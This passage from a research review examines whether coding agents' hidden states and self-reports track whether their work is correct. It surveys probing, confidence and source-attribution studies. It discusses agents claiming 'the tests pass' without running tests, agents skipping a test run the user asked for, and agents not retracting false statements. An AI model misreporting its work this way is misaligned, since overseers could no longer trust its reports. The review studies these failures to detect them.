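A low J can therefore mean either that the model never learned a fact or that it can't retrieve it at the moment. Looking the fact up would help in both cases, but more reasoning might be enough in the second case.

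### Deciding when to look something up

Developers can use such a score to trigger a search. For example, the surrounding program might search the web whenever J is below 0.5 and otherwise let the model answer from memory. Fu and colleagues mention this use but don't test it, though their error rates show how often the rule would choose correctly.

On 1,000 new questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave 328 wrong answers. The rule would have skipped the search for about 224 of these, because J was above 0.5, and searched needlessly for about 82 correct answers. After the full training, the model gave 308 wrong answers. The rule would have skipped the search for about 133 of these and searched needlessly for about 127 correct answers.

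Stronger models make fewer errors but do not necessarily flag more of them. Park and colleagues asked GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, a set of trivia questions, and in a separate conversation asked each model whether it knew the answers. The figures below, calculated from their results, show what would happen per 1,000 questions if the model searched whenever it had said it didn't know the answer.

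| Model | Wrong answers from memory | Wrong answers the rule would send to search | Needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 148 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 8 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 32 | 146 |

Gemini's yes or no matched its actual success 90.7% of the time, the best rate of the three, mainly because it was usually right and answered yes to 96% of questions. The rule would have caught only 8 of its 73 errors.

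A stricter threshold would require more searches but catch more errors, provided that the score ranks questions well. In Fu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, raising the threshold before any training made the model answer fewer questions, but its answers were no more accurate. After they trained the model's judgment, raising the threshold improved accuracy.

This kind of trigger is suited to stable facts, such as which planet is largest, but less suited to an agent's claims about its own work. A coding agent may correctly estimate a 95% chance that the tests will pass after a small edit. If it followed a rule based on that estimate, it would skip the test run even if the user had asked for one.

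### How evidence changes the score

An agent might also use J after a search to decide whether it has found enough. Fu and colleagues tested how J responds to added text by placing short contexts before 1,460 questions, leaving out any context that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Mean J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
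| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic raised J more than correct ones did, but made the answers slightly less accurate. An agent that kept searching until J was high enough might therefore stop after finding a misleading page. Unrelated words sharply lowered J without making the answers worse. As in the consistency experiment, these results come from the model that Fu and colleagues had trained to judge itself, so a model without that training might respond differently.

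J can also become more accurate without the model getting new evidence or checking anything. On 440 mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues gradually showed a model more of its own reasoning before asking whether it could solve the problem. AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 with the full reasoning.

J is best understood as an estimate of whether the model will succeed. Reading a test result can raise it, and so can reading a plausible but false paragraph on the same subject. J might be 0.95 for an agent's ability to say whether the tests pass, either because the agent has just seen "14 passed" or because the edit looks harmless. The hidden states behind the score might still differ between the two cases.

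## Whether an agent's hidden states show that its work is correct

Several groups have trained probes on the hidden states of coding agents as they work, to predict whether the code is correct or whether the task will succeed. None of the probes predicts whether the agent has tested anything, but an internal signal of correctness or likely success could lead an agent to write "The tests pass" without a test result.

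### Probing an agent while it edits code

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The median run had 52 steps, each a model response and the output of its tool call, but only two edits. After each edit, the researchers saved the code and tested it outside the agent's session. They then labeled every token the agent wrote with the test results for its latest edit.

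They trained a separate linear probe for each of four properties at five of the models' 40 layers. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

| Property of the current code | Qwen3.6: Verified / Pro | Laguna: Verified / Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.78 |
| Passes all the benchmark's tests | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
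| Fails a test that passed at the start | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.75 |

As a control, Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUROCs fell to about 0.50. They also kept all runs of the same task together, in either the training data or the test data. When they applied the probes that predict whether all tests pass to the other benchmark without retraining, the AUROCs at the best layers were still 0.65 to 0.78.

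Some of this accuracy may come from detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, which is much simpler than detecting the quality of the code. An agent cannot have reduced the number of failing tests before its first edit, so all states before that edit have the same label. Suppose 40% of the states come before the first edit, and the code has improved in half of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would then have an AUROC of 0.79. Shuffling the labels does not control for this, because it also removes the relationship between editing and the label. A probe that relied on this relationship would probably also work on the other benchmark.

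### Predicting code the agent has not written yet

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict what the label would be a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro for the current code. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and to 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. The researchers call how far ahead the probes can predict the "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps.

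The horizon counts steps to a later state of the code, not to the agent's next test run, so it does not measure how long before a test the result becomes predictable. A typical run has so few edits that the code may be unchanged 25 steps later. And if a model usually fails a certain task, a probe that can identify the task can predict failure at any distance, which might explain why the scores level off instead of falling to 0.50.

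### Averaging over an agent's actions

The probes in *Claim Laundering* (2026) predict whether a single action took effect. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) instead uses probes to predict whether a whole run will succeed. Its agents had up to ten turns to solve tasks with shell commands, SQL queries, or Python.

For each action, the researchers take the final-layer hidden state at the action's last token, just before the environment runs it. If a run has n such states a₁ to aₙ, the probe uses their average:

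ā = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n.

They compress this average to 64 numbers, which keep the directions in which runs differ most, and fit a logistic regression to predict success.

The researchers leave the final "submit" command out of the average because a probe might learn to recognise the command itself. An agent submits when it considers the task finished, while a run without a submission may have used up its ten turns, so the probe could predict success from how the run ended. If an agent submits immediately, there is no other action to use, so they keep the submit state.

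Each cell below gives the AUROC of this probe, followed by that of the stronger of two baselines that do not use hidden states.

| Model | Shell (200 tasks) | SQL (1,014) | Python (971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.65 |

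The stronger baseline uses 48 features of the run, mostly describing how the probabilities of the model's own words changed from step to step. The weaker one uses only the average probability. Mammen and colleagues did not collect the agent's stated confidence, so their results do not show whether the probe would do better than asking the agent how confident it is.

### What agents say about finished work

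Asking agents whether a solution is correct has worked poorly on hard tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models, all since superseded, attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the solution was correct. It could read the changed code but not run it or its tests. In a separate condition, an agent estimated the chance of success before any agent had attempted the task.

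| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate afterwards | AUROC afterwards | AUROC beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution did not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them worse, though the differences are within the noise. For one task in a web browser's code, the agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a name it could not look up. The agent that saw the finished patch judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

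Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded. Asking the second agent to look for bugs made the estimates less overconfident, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about equally for right and wrong solutions.

These AUROCs are far below the 0.83 that Silva and colleagues report on the same benchmark, but the models and the things predicted differ. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. They asked two models whether programs they had written were correct, and compared the probability of "Yes" with a probe on the same hidden states. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC was 0.76 for the answer and 0.88 for the probe. For gpt-oss-20b, it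 was 0.70 and 0.86. When the probe was tested on programs in a different language from its training programs, its advantage fell to about 0.04 for Qwen3-Coder and disappeared for gpt-oss.

### Right answers in the middle of reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, had earlier found a similar signal in six open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They split the models' reasoning on mostly mathematical problems at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether the answer in each piece was right. The probe for one of the larger models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reached an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics contest. For a smaller one, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, correctness was partly predictable before the model had written out its next answer. On another mathematics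 test, stopping this smaller model once the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but do not use it efficiently. The model did continue longer than it needed to, but the signal might still have influenced when it stopped. The extra reasoning was also not a check, because it brought in no new evidence.

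### Predicting success before there is anything to test

Correctness is sometimes predictable before the model has written any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), Qwen3-4B read 444 programming problems, and a probe used only the model's hidden state at the end of each problem to predict whether its first solution would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, and it was still 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of problem length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

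The model had no solution to test at that point, so this signal cannot show that it tested one. The signal could reflect how hard the problem is for the model, much as a person can have a feeling of knowing before producing an answer. If an agent's later hidden states contain the same signal, a high score from those states is not evidence of a test either.

Campos and colleagues measured how much of a probe's success comes from recognising hard problems. They had each model write up to ten solutions per problem, then computed the probe's AUROC over all pairs of right and wrong solutions, and again over only the pairs from the same problem.

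| Where the probe reads the hidden state | Qwen3-Coder: all pairs / same problem | gpt-oss: all pairs / same problem |
|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 / 0.514 | 0.720 / 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 / 0.620 | 0.864 / 0.781 |

A probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the problem can't distinguish between two solutions to that problem, because the model hasn't written either one yet. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe still did almost as well over all pairs as the probe that read the state after the code. For gpt-oss, the state after the code did contain a good deal of information about the particular solution, but the score for pairs of solutions to the same problem fell from 0.781 to 0.623 in a new programming language.

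*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, early hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. Silva and colleagues collected up to ten runs per task, so they could make the same comparison for agents, but they report only scores pooled across all tasks.

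### Length, error messages and the agent's own opinion

The length of a run can also predict its outcome. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. Hidden states can reflect how far along a run is, so a probe might predict failure from length alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests for this by comparing probes after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns with a classifier given only the position in the text and the number of turns. Both are tested on tasks not used to train them.

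Error messages create the opposite problem from predictions made too early. If the agent has just read "2 failed", its next hidden states will probably reflect those words, and a probe can predict that the code is wrong by detecting them. The probes in both agent studies use states recorded after the agent has seen earlier outputs. Mammen and colleagues read each state before the corresponding action runs, but by the third action the agent may already have seen two error messages. A classifier that counted errors in the outputs would show how much this matters, but neither study includes one.

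A probe might also track the agent's opinion of its work rather than whether the work is correct. In Lu's experiments, the direction associated with a model's judgment of its own answers still predicted that judgment when transferred from mathematics to film questions and back, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The direction associated with actual correctness had an AUROC below 0.5 in all eight transfers. Controlling for the likelihood and length of the answers did not change this pattern.

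Even a hidden state that controls what the model says about correctness may not show whether the model is right. Campos and colleagues looked for a small part of the hidden state that would transfer the model's verdict when copied from one program's run into another's. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying this part produced the intended "Yes" or "No" 91% to 95% of the time. On programs in a new programming language, a probe on the same part scored only 0.52 to 0.58 at predicting whether the verdict was correct.

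### Before and after a test result

None of these studies compares hidden states just before and just after a test result while holding the code's correctness fixed. Mammen and colleagues come closest with a second method, which uses cosine distance, among other measures, to track how far the hidden state moves between points such as the end of an action and the end of its output. But they use these movements to predict success, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79, and do not match runs by whether the code was correct.

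The comparison is possible because running tests normally leaves the code unchanged. Suppose an agent has just edited the function that confuses days and months. An experimenter could save the session at that point and continue it in five ways. Each time, the experimenter would add the same neutral sentence, "The edit to the date function is done", and read the hidden state at the sentence's last word.

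| What the agent sees after the edit | Estimate that the code is correct | Signal for having tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test run: "14 passed" | Rises | Rises |
| Its own test run: "2 failed, 12 passed" | Falls | Rises |
| Its own test run: timed out with no result | Little change | Little change |
| A log from before the edit: "14 passed" | May rise | Little change |
| An unrelated file of similar length | Little change | Little change |

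The failed test is the most useful case because it is as much a check as the passing one, but it should make the agent less sure of the code. The old log controls for the words "14 passed", and the unrelated file controls for length. All five continuations start from the same session, so they share the same task and code.

Let P, F and U be the average hidden states after a pass, a failure and an unrelated file. The direction associated with having tested is then

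½ (P + F) − U,

and the direction associated with the estimate of correctness is P − F. The first direction is free of the estimate only if a pass raises it as much as a failure lowers it. For the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied, the average rates imply that about 31% of first solutions were correct. This rose to 52% for solutions that passed the agent's own check and fell to about 7% for those in which the check reported an error. A model that judged the results accurately would therefore move by similar amounts, about 20 points up or 24 down. Real agents may become too confident after a pass, so the experimenter should also compare tested code with untested edits, such as a corrected comment, about which the model is equally sure.

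The experiment needs both correct code and wrong code that passes the tests. Wrong solutions that pass are easy to find, as the 52% above implies. If the signal for having tested is equally strong for both kinds of code, it does not depend on the code being correct.

Silva and colleagues have published their runs, which should contain many test commands between edits and would allow a first version of the comparison, though without the matched continuations. A classifier that reads only the text would also easily find test output that is only a few lines back. The experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement after twenty more steps of other work, because agents often write their reports long after the last test.

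## Telling one's own words from someone else's

By the time an agent writes its report, its context may contain the words "the tests pass" in a tool's output, a message from the user, or something the agent wrote itself. A model that retrieves the words without their source could mistake its own prediction for a test result. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard studied this kind of confusion by giving six open models a word-pair task that psychologists use with people. The models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

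### Judging the source at once

In each trial, the model had to either repeat the second word of a complete pair or fill in a missing second word with one of its own. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (self-generated) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The model did all this in a single reply in one format and was asked the questions one at a time in the other.

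The models correctly identified all of their own words, but a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and Gemma 3 12B tended to give that answer. When the questions came one at a time, it correctly copied 129 of 144 supplied words, then labeled nearly half of those 129 as its own. Llama 3.3 made no mistakes on either kind of word in that format, so it could tell them apart.

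Some errors began as copying mistakes. In the single-reply format, Gemma 3 12B replaced the supplied word with a different one 63.2% of the time. If a model reads "bed, pillow", writes "sleep", and then answers that it made the word up, the study counts the answer as an error, though it is arguably right about the word the model wrote. Whenever Gemma 3 12B copied the word correctly in this format, it also named the source correctly.

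### Judging the source after a delay

In a second experiment, the models first worked through a list of 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them complete and half with a blank. Each test message, sent later in the same conversation, contained only the first word of a pair, and the model had to say where the second word had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, which gave 72,000 judgments. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each answer, including the correct source of the word.

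| | Supplied words judged correctly | Self-generated words judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, most models could hardly distinguish words they had made up from words supplied to them (their d′ was near 0). The models answered "external" for 76.3% of the supplied words and 61.5% of their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues argue that the source monitoring framework predicts the models' higher accuracy on supplied words, but a preference for answering "external" would produce the same pattern.

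Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. The study's formula keeps d′ finite when a model makes no mistakes, so a perfect score is about 2.77 for 10 pairs and 3.38 for 20. Llama was therefore fairly close to perfect on the short list and much further from it on the long one.

Even when the models had copied a supplied word correctly, they judged its source correctly only 79.1% of the time without feedback and 53.4% with it, so copying errors do not explain the poor results.

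### The answer was still in the text

Unlike a person taking the delayed test, the models could look back at the list, because it was still in their context. They only had to find the message containing the test word and see whether a second word or a blank followed it, which a short program could do without error.

During the list, the model's replies for both kinds of pair consist of a word and a rating of how related the two words are, so only the message before each reply shows whether the word was supplied. A model might therefore go wrong by looking up the test word and retrieving the second word from its own reply, which contains the right word but doesn't show where it came from. The test instructions may have encouraged this, since they refer to the word the model "reported", and it had reported a word in both cases.

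This explanation is untested, because Ranjan and colleagues did not examine what the models attended to. If it is right, the models could retrieve text from the conversation without retrieving who put it there, and finding the source would take a second lookup that they often didn't make. The failed tool calls described earlier may be similar, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reported them far more honestly once it had to state whether each had worked.

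The required format also left the models no room to reason before answering. An experimenter could ask them to quote the original message first and then name its source. If accuracy rose to nearly 100%, the models would have had access to the information all along. An agent that finds "the tests pass" in one of its earlier messages needs to take the same step and look for test output before that message.

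The whole list may not always have been available. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default, and if a conversation exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have been missing. This probably didn't affect Llama 3.3 much on the short list, given how well it did, but it might have contributed to its lower score on the long one.

### What feedback did to answers and confidence

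Feedback made the models less inclined to answer "external", but it did not raise their average accuracy, because its effect varied widely between models. After 10 pairs with feedback, Llama 3.3 reached a d′ of 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 because it now tended to call supplied words its own and its own words supplied. A score that far below 0 means Gemma could partly tell the two sources apart but swapped their labels.

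As Llama's answers improved, its confidence became misleading. It tended to be more confident in its wrong judgments than in its correct ones (AUROC 0.34).

That figure reflects only the runs in which Llama made a mistake, because a run without mistakes cannot contribute to the score, and each run had only 10 judgments. It also combines supplied words with Llama's own. Suppose a model always rates its confidence 5 for supplied words and 4 for its own, and makes most of its mistakes on supplied words. Its mistakes will then have higher ratings on average, even though its confidence never varies within either kind of word. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low score to a difference of this sort. Among supplied words alone, Llama's confidence became more informative with feedback.

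Across all the models, confidence after the delay barely predicted accuracy. In runs with both correct and wrong answers, the average rating for the two differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale, and which model was answering mattered far more.

### How people compare

As described earlier, people also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were given. But they are well above chance at telling the two apart, unlike most of these models after the delay.

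People's errors also depend on what the memories are like. Garrison and colleagues found that people were less accurate on pairs they had heard than on pairs they had read, but only for words they had imagined. People can also misjudge closely related pairs, because the second word comes to mind so easily that they don't remember thinking of it. How closely the words were related made little difference to the models' delayed judgments.

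Feedback appears to help people more. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024), a conference poster, compared feedback on accuracy with feedback on speed. Accuracy feedback made people better at identifying the source of imagined items and at judging their own performance on those items.

These comparisons are rough, because the human studies used different designs. The models are also small or old by current standards, and four of the six are versions of Gemma 3. Llama 4, the largest, did no better than much smaller models on several measures. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the researchers suggest that the number used matters more than the total, but one such model is weak evidence. Word pairs are also much simpler than the mixture of files, tool outputs and messages an agent works with. And since the study did not measure hidden states, it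 cannot show whether the models that failed had lost the information or just did not use it.

### Recognising a text by its style

A model can also judge whether it wrote something from the style alone, without any record of who produced it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, showed a small Llama 3 model summaries and continuations of articles, one at a time, and asked whether it had written them. Depending on the dataset, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's version in 52% to 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Before its training as an assistant, the same model performed at chance.

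When the two texts were the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from a person's, but no longer reliably from another language model's. It seems to have learned to recognize assistants' writing in general more than its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the judgment in the model's hidden states. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly identified both authors, and averaged the difference between its hidden states for its own text and for the person's. They then removed the parts of this average associated with particular answer words, such as "yes" or "I". Steering along the resulting direction in the middle layers made the model claim that it had written every text, or that it had written none, regardless of the real author. For example, the model normally attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with steering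 it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

The model also uses this direction without any steering. When the researchers removed it from the hidden states, the share of texts the model claimed as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%. Steering toward the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question at the layer where steering worked best, so the direction does not simply make the model agree with things. Steering away from it had a modest effect on that question.

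The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. So although the direction controls what the model says about authorship, it responds to whether a text sounds like an assistant. That might help an agent tell raw test output from its own prose, but it would not help with two sentences the agent wrote in the same style, one after running the tests and the other after only predicting their result.

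Models' judgments of authorship can also depend on how good the work is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes some research in which models could distinguish their own outputs, and other research in which they just picked the answer they thought best. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised which earlier turns were its own with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. They also found that some models claimed successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones.

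### A signal that the verdict does not use

Models react differently to their own text even when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about each next word while reading responses to the same 20 prompts. Their measure was entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. Each of the five models had lower entropy on its own responses than on those of the other four.

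The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models tested and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, it remained when the text appeared as a user's message or had no label, so internal representations of who is speaking can depend more on a text's style than on its label. Part of the effect seems to come from surprise, since a model's own words are close to what it would have predicted, and steering toward the internal representation of low surprise lowered entropy.

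G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B did not use this signal when asked whether an answer was its own. In one test, the model freely chose a food to write about and correctly reported that the answer was its own. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's question with those of a request to describe haggis. The model now reported that the beginning of its answer was not its own, apparently because the answer no longer matched the request in the cache. The researchers could produce this error in all eight topics they tried.

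The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished the answer, just before it began to consider who wrote that answer. The model therefore formed its verdict when asked, rather than retrieving one it had formed earlier. In a related test, changing only the part of the hidden states that represents surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while changing everything else had the full effect.

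This is a clear case of a model computing a signal but not using it in its report. The experiment used short conversations and a model well behind current ones. G. and Lindsey do not know what happens when an agent's own text alternates with long tool outputs.

### One wrong claim under different labels

Labels also affect what a model says about a claim. Chat models receive text labelled by role, such as user message, tool result or the model's own reply. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models point out an error more often when the same words appear under a different role.

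The researchers placed a wrong statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in the model's written reasoning and kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it. In the comparison conditions, they left the original statement in place but also repeated it exactly as a user message, a tool result or a note labelled as memory before asking for the audit. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, usually with 30 problems per combination.

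Repeating the claim under another role significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it in 10 of the 12 combinations, with significant gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. For two of the models, the researchers also checked the final answers to the arithmetic problems:

| Where the claim appeared again | Qwen2.5-72B: named the error / right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B: named the error / right final answer |
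|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% / 76.7% | 0.0% / 70.0% |
| User message | 43.3% / 86.7% | 60.0% / 80.0% |
| Tool result | 43.3% / 76.7% | 3.3% / 86.7% |
| Memory note | 70.0% / 80.0% | 86.7% / 56.7% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant, but with only 30 problems, the test could have missed large changes. For Llama with the memory note, the plausible change ranges from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. The first row is more informative. Llama never pointed out the planted error when it appeared only in its own reasoning, yet it got 70% of the final answers right. It usually worked out the correct value and carried on without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong.

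A model's failure to retract a claim is poor evidence that it still relies on the claim. For example, an agent might write that the tests pass, see one fail when it runs them later, and fix the code without withdrawing the statement.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the role label. Drawing attention to the claim by repeating it inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen named the error only from 16.7% to 23.3%. But another of their controls suggests that the word "memory" accounts for much of the difference. When they kept the same role but replaced "memory" with a nonsense tag, the rate fell from 70.0% to 30.0%, no higher than when they put the claim in plain brackets with no role of its own (33.3%).

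The effect was weaker in models that already found most of the errors. In a small test, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, named the error every time, wherever the claim appeared. The researchers wrote the wrong statements themselves and placed them where the model's reasoning would be, so the experiment shows how models treat claims that look like their own. Models may treat mistakes they actually made differently.

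## Telling what was read from what was recalled

A model can give the same answer whether it read the answer in a document or recalled it from training. Asked for the capital of France, it will answer "Paris" whether the document it is given names the capital or is about melting snow. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what models reply when someone then asks where the answer came from, which they call a source report. An agent faces a similar question about a claim like "the tests pass", which it may have read in a test's output or only expected to be true.

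The researchers compare three explanations of how a model produces its source report:

- It rereads the document and looks for the answer there.
- It judges the answer against what it knows. If the answer is "Tokyo", for example, it infers that the answer must have come from the document.
- It reads a trace. While answering, it left information about the source in its KV cache, and it now uses that information.

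### The same answer with different documents

Afendulev and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and a 32B model from each family, with Qwen's written reasoning turned off. They started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and wrote four types of one-sentence documents for each fact.

| Document | Example | Model's answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Document |
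| False fact | "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Document |
| Irrelevant fact | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Neutral sentence | "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Own knowledge |

The researchers instructed the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. They kept only runs in which both the answer and the source report matched the table. They kept 92% to 100% of runs, except for OLMo-3-7B when the document was irrelevant. It often refused to answer in that case, so they kept about 81%.

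Judging the answer can't be the whole explanation, because "Paris" leads to different reports in different rows of the table. Rereading the document would explain all four rows.

To test whether the model was rereading the document or using a trace left earlier, the researchers edited the KV cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so each later word had the same position in every run. The researchers could therefore copy cached keys and values from one run into another without changing any of the words.

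### Changing the document after the answer

In one test, the model read in a document that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then either deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of a sentence about Canada. In every eligible run of all four models, the model still reported the document as its source. It could read the replacement, since it quoted the new sentence correctly whenever the researchers asked.

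The researchers also tried the reverse. After the model had answered "Paris" from memory with the Canada sentence in its context, they replaced that sentence with "The capital of France is Paris." The model still always reported its own knowledge as the source, even though the document now contained the answer. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, at most 1.6% of reports changed in any of these tests.

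The models therefore did not write their reports by looking up the answer in the document they had at that point. Similarly, in the earlier word-pair task, most models misjudged where a word had come from even though the original message was still in their context. An agent asked whether it saw a test result might also answer without looking back at the output.

### Transplanting the question and answer

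The researchers next paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, the model answered "Paris" after reading a document that stated the fact, and in the other after reading one about snow. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and left the recipient's document unchanged.

The recipient's report changed to match the donor's in every eligible pair, in both directions and in all four models. A model whose only document was about snow now reported taking "Paris" from that document. Copying from a run with the same type of document changed no reports. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the donor's.

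The recipient had the same document, question and answer before and after the transplant, so neither rereading nor judging can explain the change. The model's report depended on something it had computed while processing the question and answer.

Most of this information was in the cache entries for the question. In three of the models, transplanting only the question changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer changed at most 3%. This doesn't show that the model determined the source before it began to answer, because the researchers counted the prompt's last tokens as part of the question, and the model chooses the first word of its answer while processing the final one.

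When the answer is false, the model may still partly infer its source from the answer itself. Transplanting the question's cache entries from a run with a neutral sentence changed Qwen3-32B's report to "knowledge" in 95.8% of cases when it had answered "Paris" from a true document, but in only 25.8% when it had answered "Tokyo" from a false one. The model may have taken the wrong answer as a sign that it came from the document, or the cache entries for "Tokyo" may also have held information about the source. Afendulev and colleagues accept that models may combine several mechanisms.

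### Steering the source report

If the trace has a consistent form, it should be possible to change the report without a donor run. For the two smaller models, the researchers computed a steering vector from the cached values:

d = average over facts of (V̄ with a true document − V̄ with an irrelevant document)

V′ = V ± αd

Here V is the value vector at one token, and V̄ is its average over the tokens of the question or of the answer. The researchers computed a separate d for the question and for the answer at each layer. Adding d makes the cached values more like those of runs with a supporting document, and subtracting it does the opposite. α sets the size of the shift, and α = 1 shifts the values by the average difference between the two kinds of run.

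The researchers computed d from some types of fact, such as capitals and languages, and tested it on others, such as painters and inventors. With α = 3, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across the four types of document. Random vectors of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The steered models could still repeat their answers and quote the document in the cases the researchers checked, so steering had not simply confused them.

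At α = 1, however, steering reversed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and document. The near-perfect results required steering at two or three times the natural difference, which might change a model's behaviour in ways that ordinary processing never does.

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims, either stated confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or presented as unverified rumours. Models followed the confident version more often, and steering could make them follow either the claim or their own knowledge. To find out how much the models normally relied on the steering direction, Shih and colleagues swapped the naturally occurring values along it between the two versions of a prompt. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the difference in how often the models followed the claim.

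### Restoring one part of the cache

Afendulev and colleagues ran a similar test on source reports. They again transplanted the donor's question and answer, but then restored the recipient's original value along the steering direction:

v_clamp = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

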